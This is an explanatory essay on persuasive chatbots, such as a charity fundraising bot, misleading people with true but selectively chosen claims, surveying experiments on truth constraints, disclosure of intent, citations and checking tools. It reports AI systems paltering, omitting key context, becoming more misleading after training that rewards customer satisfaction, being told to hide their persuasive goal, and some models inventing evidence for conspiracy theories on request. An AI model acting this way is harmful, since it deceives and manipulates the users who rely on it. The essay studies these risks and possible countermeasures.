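When there are 20 findings about a charity, almost every poor charity has at least three favourable ones, so a donor learns almost nothing from seeing three. A chatbot that can search the whole web has far more than 20 pages to choose from. Retrieval can therefore make the selection of claims less informative even if it makes each claim more reliable.

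### When silence gives the persuader away

Economists have a more reassuring theory about evidence that a persuader can hide but not fake. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that people should treat silence as bad news, which would push persuaders to reveal what they know.

Suppose an inspector privately grades each charity A, B or C and gives it a certificate, which it can show to donors or withhold. If donors assumed that a silent charity was average, every charity with an A would show its certificate. Silence would then mean a B or a C, so the charities with a B would show theirs too, to avoid being taken for a C. Donors could then work out every grade, because only charities with a C would have a reason to stay silent.

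The same logic would protect the donor in the earlier example if the donor knew there were ten findings and the chatbot could show as many as it liked. Showing only three would suggest that the other seven were unfavourable, and the chance that the charity was good would fall to 4%. The chatbot would do better to show all its favourable findings, and the donor could count them.

That protection fails if the persuader has room for only a few facts. The worked example in PersuaBot's prompt sets a reply length of about 75 words, enough for perhaps three findings. A donor can't tell whether the chatbot left out other findings because they were unfavourable or because they didn't fit.

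A system can mislead with true claims if the listener doesn't know how much evidence it has. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) analyses a persuader who is the only one who knows how much data they hold. A nearly optimal strategy is to exaggerate, then show real data selected to have the mixture of results people would expect if the exaggeration were true. For example, a fundraiser with many findings about a bad charity could pick seven favourable ones and three unfavourable ones to match the record people would expect of a good charity, and the reply would seem balanced.

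Even when listeners have the information they need, they don't discount enough. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested this with 414 students in a game much like the charity example. A sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow, along with some balls drawn from it, each marked with a letter from A to D. The letter A appeared on 45% of the balls in a red urn and 10% of those in a yellow one, so an A was evidence for red. The sender could show a few of the drawn balls to a receiver, who then estimated the chance that the urn was red. Senders earned more when that estimate was higher, whatever the true colour.

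Senders who had three balls and could show all of them showed only 63% on average, mostly hiding the bad ones. Senders who had ten balls and could show up to three used 95% of their allowance. They nearly always had good balls to show, so they selected those instead of showing fewer than allowed.

Receivers became more sceptical when the sender had more balls to choose from, but not by enough. For messages that looked equally good, they lowered their estimates by about 25 points when the sender had ten balls instead of three, while the best response to how senders actually behaved was 31 points. With 50 balls, they lowered their estimates by 28 points, while the best response was 43. These receivers knew the size of the pool and the sender's incentive, and they saw every available ball after each round. Someone talking to a fundraising chatbot has less information and would probably correct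 for selection even less.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) also found that many people were not sceptical enough when a sender withheld information, at least without repeated feedback. Donors rarely get such feedback because they seldom learn how a charity used their money.

When senders could show three balls out of ten, 9% belonged to a group that Farina and colleagues call "deception averse". These senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow. They earned about 32 points a round, compared with 60 for senders who always showed their best evidence. Training a chatbot only to change beliefs would presumably discourage this restraint, because it lowers the reward.

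### Conspiracy theories with accurate evidence

Conspiracy theories are a useful test of paltering because most are false, so believing them more usually takes people further from the truth. Costello and colleagues checked the theories their participants had chosen and found that 91% were false and 2% were true.

US adults each named a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked for about five minutes with GPT-4o, which was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. In Study 2, with 814 people, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence. In Study 3, with 818 people, the prompt replaced that permission with a truth constraint, an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

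| | Study 2: free to invent | Study 3: truth constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | 11.9 points | 4.6 points |
| Fall in belief when arguing against it | 12.9 points | 11.0 points |
| False claims when arguing for it | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims when arguing against it | 4.5% | 4.0% |

GPT-4o's safeguards did little to prevent the increase in belief in Study 2, since a version without them had raised belief by a similar 13.6 points in Study 1. Adding the truth constraint cut this effect by more than 60%, while the small drop in the effect of arguing against theories could easily be due to chance. However, the comparison is between two separately recruited groups, and Costello and colleagues label the Study 3 results exploratory. Study 3's participants were also about 11 years younger on average, although age did not reliably predict how much people's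 beliefs changed in the pooled data.

Part of the drop came from the model not arguing its assigned side. In Study 3, GPT-4o argued for the theory in only 85.2% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In many of the others, it began by laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in the conversations where it didn't comply.

When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, the effect was between seven and eight points, or 64% of the Study 2 effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall drop largely to the model's failure to comply, but these figures suggest that non-compliance explains about three of the seven points lost and weaker arguments explain about four. The model may also have declined mainly when it could find little true evidence for a theory. If so, the 64% comes from the theories that were easiest to defend with facts.

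These results can be read as evidence that truth constraints help a great deal. A single change to the prompt, with no retrieval or fact-checking, removed most of the model's ability to promote false theories and left it about as good at correcting them. An accuracy rule most hinders persuaders who argue against the facts, which is what a regulator would want.

The other reading is that a model can still palter, or mislead with true statements, under a truth constraint. People who heard mostly accurate claims still became more confident in theories that were almost all false. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model picked suggestive facts, left out context and placed true claims side by side to imply a false conclusion. They distinguish the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion, and a truth constraint mainly improves local truth.

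The evidence for paltering is indirect. GPT-4o made about 12 relevant claims per conversation in Study 3, and 5.9% of them were false, or roughly two false claims in every three conversations. These could account for some of the effect, but the quarter of conversations with the highest average accuracy still raised belief by 5.1 points, slightly more than the overall figure. A confident chatbot might also make a theory seem more respectable whatever facts it mentions. Researchers would need to label which true claims were misleading and vary them at random to separate these explanations.

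Participants in Study 2 rated the chatbot as about equally unbiased whether it argued for or against the theory. They seem to have been more like the trusting donor than the one who allows for selection.

Corrections could also work less well against paltering. After the Study 2 conversations that promoted a theory, participants learned that the model had probably misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 15.4 points, to below its starting level. After a conversation with only true claims, a second chatbot would have no false claims to rebut and would have to supply the missing facts instead.

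Requiring every claim to be true may limit ordinary persuasion less than it did here. GPT-4o sometimes ended up arguing against the conspiracy theory it was supposed to promote, because the facts were evidence against it. A fundraiser for a badly run charity would rarely have that problem, since even a bad charity has helped someone, and the fundraiser can describe that truthfully.

Newer models also differ in how they behave when the prompt allows them to make up claims. In Study 4, GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the relevant conversations and lowered belief in it by 14 points on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

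### Training that rewards a satisfied customer

Training can cause paltering, as can a prompt that assigns the model a side. Liang and colleagues studied shopping assistants that had information about a product's features when the customer could see only its price. They compared two small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies people rate highly. In this study, the training rewarded immediate customer satisfaction, and paltering became 57.8% more frequent.

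The team then estimated how much different kinds of misleading language harmed customers' choices. Paltering was associated with a fall of 0.49 in a score for how good the purchase was before training, and 0.89 after. For claims made without evidence, the fall was 0.53 before training and 0.58 after. In this test, a check that caught only unsupported claims would have missed paltering, the more harmful of the two after training.

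The models are old by current standards, and another language model labelled the paltering (misleading with true statements). People asked to label the same kinds of language barely agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, although the labelling model matched the human majority 70% to 90% of the time. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini's rate of paltering rose by 9.7% when it was given a conflict of interest between the user and an institution, a kind of conflict that every fundraising chatbot has.

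### Searching for the other side

Searching for evidence on both sides, using independent sources and requiring important context at the retrieval stage could make a persuasive chatbot's selection of evidence less misleading. These changes all seem to be untested in such chatbots, at least in experiments that measure whether people end up with more accurate beliefs. Researchers have tested ways to detect omissions, though in other kinds of text.

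A system could search for both sides by following each supportive query with one for the strongest evidence against the same point. For the worried donor, it could search for investigations into the charity's use of money. The extra queries would take little compute, but they wouldn't help much if the corpus were still the charity's own website. They might even do harm, because the chatbot could truthfully say that it had looked for criticism and found none. The corpus therefore needs independent sources first, such as regulators' decisions and newspaper investigations.

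The system would also have to decide how much of each side to show, and an equal split can mislead. If a chatbot always showed three favourable and three unfavourable findings from the ten in the earlier example, a trusting donor would put the chance that the charity was good at 40%, whether the charity had three favourable findings in total or seven.

Giving the full count would be better. With four favourable findings out of ten, the chance is 13%, and with seven it is 86%. A count is crude because real findings aren't equally important, but it at least lets people see how many findings the chatbot chose from.

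Another option is to require the system to give any context that would change the listener's conclusion. For the 85% figure, that might include what counts as programme spending, how similar charities compare, and whether anyone has found misuse. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025), on misinformation in the news, sorts omissions into eight types, including missing background, missing comparisons, played-down risks and silence about who was responsible. A developer could use such a list to check a reply before the system sends it.

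The hard part is deciding which facts matter enough. Fox, Markham and colleagues (*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, 2026) had two leading models grade the importance of details from medical consultations. Without written criteria, the models' agreement was barely above chance (kappa 0.18). With a written rubric, kappa was 0.66, but for a different pair of models and a different set of details. A charity with a fundraising chatbot would probably need a similar rubric, preferably written by someone outside the charity.

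A simpler rule, such as a minimum number of facts in every appeal, would achieve very little. Farina and colleagues concluded that requiring senders to show their full allowance of balls would be largely ineffective when senders had many to choose from, because those senders were already showing nearly as many as they could.

### Scoring what a reply leaves out

Measuring how many claims pass a fact-check can't detect omissions, and language models are bad at noticing them. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one intact version and one containing a single error, and tested whether a model that read the consultation's transcript would score the flawed note lower. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, results across eight ways of setting up the model as a judge ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered details, but from 0.50 to 0.63 for missing details.

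Rewording the instructions or having several judges vote did not solve the problem. The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. Even in its most sensitive form, this method flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. Human reviewers may do better, since physicians in an earlier experiment caught omissions about as often as other errors.

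The same method could work for a persuasive chatbot. Someone would list the important facts about a charity from independent sources, and a model would check which ones the chatbot had mentioned by the end of the conversation. But a clinical note can be checked against a transcript that contains everything it should record, and there is no such complete record of a charity's conduct. A fundraiser also can't mention everything in a short chat, so a missing fact isn't always a fault.

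A better score would measure whether an omission changes what people conclude. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) comes closer to this by comparing news previews with the full articles. It keeps only stories that readers can't interpret properly without context, such as why an event happened.

Qin and colleagues took most of the measurements needed for an omission score for their film recommender, but their persuasiveness score leaves out the cases where the chatbot oversold a film, which an omission score should count. For a charity, researchers could give one group the chatbot's conversation and another group the full file, then compare how likely each group thought it was that the charity was well run.

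### The case for a declared advocate

All advocates choose which points to present, and people don't normally call this deception. A charity's leaflet doesn't list reasons to keep your money, and a defence lawyer doesn't present the prosecution's evidence. On this view, a chatbot that openly raises money for a charity has no duty to be neutral, as long as it tells the truth.

The charity example partly supports this defence. The donor who knew how the chatbot chose its findings moved only to 55%, which was the right conclusion from what the chatbot had shown. Selection misleads people when they don't allow for it. But the students in the urn game allowed too little for the senders' motive even though they knew about it, so a chatbot that declares its purpose will probably still leave some people with a false impression.

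Advocates also usually have opponents. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) models a listener who averages the evidence from two opposing sides without correcting for selection, and cites earlier work in which opposed selection is beneficial. But in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi analyse a court where each party chooses its evidence and can try to show that the other is withholding something. They find that cross-examination makes judgments worse unless the court has suitable safeguards. A donor talking alone with a fundraising chatbot has no opposing advocate or judge to help.

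The defence is weaker for a chatbot that people don't recognize as an advocate. Most people expect a fundraiser to promote its charity, but they may expect a public health agency to give them all the relevant facts. If an agency's vaccination chatbot left out a known side effect to avoid putting people off, the agency would have abused their trust even if every sentence were accurate.

It is also weaker when someone asks a direct question. A fundraiser can reasonably open with its best story and leave the charity's problems for others to raise. The donor who talked to PersuaBot did raise one, and the chatbot replied with a spending ratio that didn't address it. A declared advocate could have given the same 85% figure and added that it came from the charity and didn't rule out misuse, and that the chatbot had no independent source to check.

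## Do citations, disclosure and checking tools protect the user?

If a chatbot claims that 85% of a charity's spending goes to programmes, a donor could check the annual report, but few people will interrupt a conversation to check every claim. Furumai and colleagues observed that participants seemed to assume all four of their chatbots were factual, although the share of supported claims ranged from 76% to 94%. This is an inference, because the survey didn't ask directly about accuracy, but nothing in the ratings suggests that people noticed how much more the plain model made up.

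In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), true claims were significantly more convincing than false ones when humans did the persuading, but not when language models did. Users who don't check a chatbot's claims may therefore not be able to rely on the true ones being more convincing. The paper also suggests that people who start out unsure may know too little about the subject to resist a false claim. Most donors are probably in that position when a chatbot describes a charity's accounts.

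### Telling people what the chatbot is for

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this kind of label and a fuller disclosure in the days before the rule took effect. All participants talked to the same chatbot, GPT-5.6 Terra with the information prompt.

One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a card before the chat, and a banner during it, stating that the content was AI-generated. The third group's card also stated that the chatbot had been told to change their opinion and not to reveal its goal. It named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted part of its prompt.

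| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 509 | 494 | 497 |
| Rise in support, out of 100 | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Factual claims by the chatbot | 4,082 | 4,152 | 4,447 |
| Claims rated accurate | 96.3% | 95.6% | 95.2% |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, probably because at least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Disclosing the intent cut persuasion by about 6.8 points compared with either of the other groups (95% interval roughly 4 to 9). Only 79% of the third group later remembered this disclosure, and the estimated effect on those who did was 8.6 points.

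People in the third group must have given less weight to accurate claims as well as false ones. Fewer than one claim in twenty was inaccurate, so ignoring only those would hardly have changed the average.

It is hard to tell whether people who knew the chatbot's intent were allowing for selected evidence or just distrusting the chatbot, because it always argued for one side and there was no balanced version for comparison. They reported looking for flaws and arguing back in their heads more often, and 15.5% openly disagreed during the chat, compared with 7.1% of those who saw no disclosure. But the disclosure card mentioned only the facts and expert opinions that the chatbot would present, not those it might leave out, so the results look more like general wariness than a correction for missing evidence.

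General wariness will sometimes be too strong and sometimes too weak. In the earlier charity example, how much the user should have discounted the chatbot's argument depended on how many findings the chatbot had to choose from. A fixed rule, such as halving every chatbot's influence, would be about right only by luck.

This could undermine a vaccination chatbot whose claims are accurate and advice sound. The disclosure also made people see the campaign's methods as less acceptable and support stronger penalties for it. Some of that reaction may have come from learning that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its goal. A health agency that gave no such instruction might lose less trust, but the experiment did not test the effect of that detail separately from the rest of the disclosure.

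A weaker warning had much less effect in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were designated as sponsored. When a chatbot was told to push the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used a search page that ranked those books near the top. Warning people in advance and labelling the books "Sponsored" lowered the chatbot's figure only to 55.5%.

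That drop was not statistically significant. Based on the published standard errors, the true change could range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one. Random choice would produce a rate of about 20%, so even a 12-point fall would remove less than a third of the chatbot's influence.

Ignoring the label may have been reasonable, since the sponsored books were chosen at random and were no worse on average than the others. Participants also may not have fully absorbed the warning. At the end, they could keep their book or take a dollar instead. After Salvi and colleagues explained the experiment and identified the sponsored books, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, and it fell just as much among people who had seen the warning and labels all along.

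### Friendly conversation and the button to check

Early builders of persuasive chatbots added small talk to make people feel heard. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar found that a conversational style can also make people more willing to believe false health information. They told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received a false answer in either a highly conversational style or a plainer one. One answer claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

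The researchers also randomly varied how people could check the answer. Some had no way to check it, and some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button they had to press before continuing, or an optional one.

People trusted the more conversational assistant more, apparently because they were less likely to think of it as a machine without human judgement. McVerry (2026) reports in Penn State's account of the study, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, that nearly half of the participants checked the answer when they had the option. The warning icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who pressed a button.

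Some people who chose to press the optional button may already have been suspicious, so the button's effect may be smaller than this suggests. Comparing everyone who had the required button with everyone who had none would avoid that problem. Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether the tool helps people spot errors or makes them doubt everything.

A second experiment included correct answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right about three of them. The chatbot was either neutral or warm, and the warm version used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" When the chatbot was wrong, people's odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high with the warm version. Someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot's mistake would have about a 67%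 chance of agreeing with the warm one's.

The estimate for correct answers was almost as large, although it narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth therefore seems to make people agree more with whatever the chatbot tells them. This makes accuracy more important for a persuasive system that adds friendly remarks to its facts, because the friendliness will make users more likely to agree with invented claims as well as true ones.

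Participants could also search the web with one click, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages (not AI tools) for every question, and 63 never opened one. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open these pages. Whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong made no detectable difference to how likely people were to do so.

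Consulting another AI was associated with better answers, but opening ordinary web pages was not. This result probably understates how useful web searches are in general, because Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose questions with confusing or conflicting search results and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading results.

### Citations that few people open

The chatbot in that experiment linked to its sources, but those links accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages that people opened. Other experiments have also found that people rarely open sources. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025), 394 people discussed controversial topics, such as universal health care, with a chatbot and then wrote a short essay. The study tested four ways of displaying sources, and each averaged less than one click per person over the whole session. People clicked least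 (0.32 times on average) when hovering over a citation showed a preview.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) describes a much smaller study in which 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even for this task, they clicked on or hovered over references less than 25% of the time for every chatbot.

Citations can increase trust even when nobody opens them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Average trust was 7.73 for answers with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant.

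For some participants, the researchers replaced the real citations with random ones from other people's questions. They report that even these raised trust, but their figures support this only weakly. Citations were associated with a 0.39-point increase in trust, and random ones with a 0.27-point decrease from that level, which leaves a gain of about 0.13. The margin of error for groups of this size is at least 0.2, so random citations may not have raised trust at all.

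People checked citations for only 9.8% of the chatbot answers that had them, and checking meant hovering over a number to see the web address. When they checked a random citation, they trusted the answer about as much as one with no citation. Finding an irrelevant link didn't noticeably reduce their trust in the chatbot's later answers.

Less obvious mismatches may be harder to notice. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website where people see answers from two unnamed AI systems that search the web, then vote for the better answer. Across about 12,000 votes, people tended to prefer answers with more citations. The researchers then checked whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. Irrelevant citations were linked to winning votes almost as strongly (coefficient 0.27) as supporting ones (0.29).

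As Miroyan and colleagues acknowledge, this is only a correlation, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways. Users may also prefer an answer without believing it. But many of the irrelevant citations in their study were near misses, where the page covered a related subject, for example, or the claim went slightly beyond its source. The random links in the experiment by Ding and colleagues came from unrelated questions, so readers could notice the problem by glancing at the address. A fundraising chatbot that retrieves pages from a charity's website is much more likely to produce near misses, which a reader can catch only by opening the page.

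Displaying sources may even help a chatbot persuade. In the experiment by He and Liu, people agreed more with claims about their topic when a sidebar kept sources visible next to the text than when they saw no sources. The other three designs had no significant effect on agreement, and the sidebar result may be due to chance because it was one of many comparisons.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large preregistered experiment in which source citations were associated with less reliance on wrong answers, but explanations by the model made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that when people checked data an AI had extracted from documents, explanations let them work quickly but made them less likely to detect errors.

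A persuasive system should therefore probably show the retrieved passage itself rather than a summary of why the passage supports its claim. PersuaBot already retrieves these passages, so it could display the relevant sentence under each claim. The user could then compare the claim with its source without leaving the conversation.

### Three errors in one appeal

These measures work differently, as the example of an invented charity, the Lantern Fund, shows. Suppose its chatbot tells a donor that the fund built 12 schools last year, when the annual report lists nine. The chatbot also uses an old page to claim that the fund works in 40 countries, though the number has since fallen to 35. It doesn't mention the audit that found staff had stolen money.

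| Problem | Opening the citation | Learning the chatbot's intent | Pressing a button that checks the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 schools instead of nine | Reveals the error | Gives a general reason for doubt | Can reveal the error |
| An outdated number of countries | Seems to confirm the claim | Gives a general reason for doubt | Can reveal the error if it finds a newer page |
| No mention of the theft | Reveals nothing, because there is no claim to cite | Gives a reason to ask what is missing | Reveals nothing, because there is no claim to check |

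Citations could make the third problem worse. A donor who opened several links and found accurate figures could reasonably trust those figures, but might wrongly conclude that the chatbot had given the full story. Of the three measures, only disclosure might prompt the donor to wonder what the chatbot left out. But disclosure can't reveal that there was a theft, and it would make the donor just as suspicious of a fund with nothing to hide.

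If the donor then asked about misuse of money, the answer would come from the same persuader and depend on the same corpus. The fund could instead include a fixed link to a regulator's page about the fund in every conversation, so that the chatbot didn't choose the source. The donor could then learn of the theft, if the regulator had recorded it. But people rarely open links, so most donors would probably never see this information unless the chatbot also had to state what the page contained.
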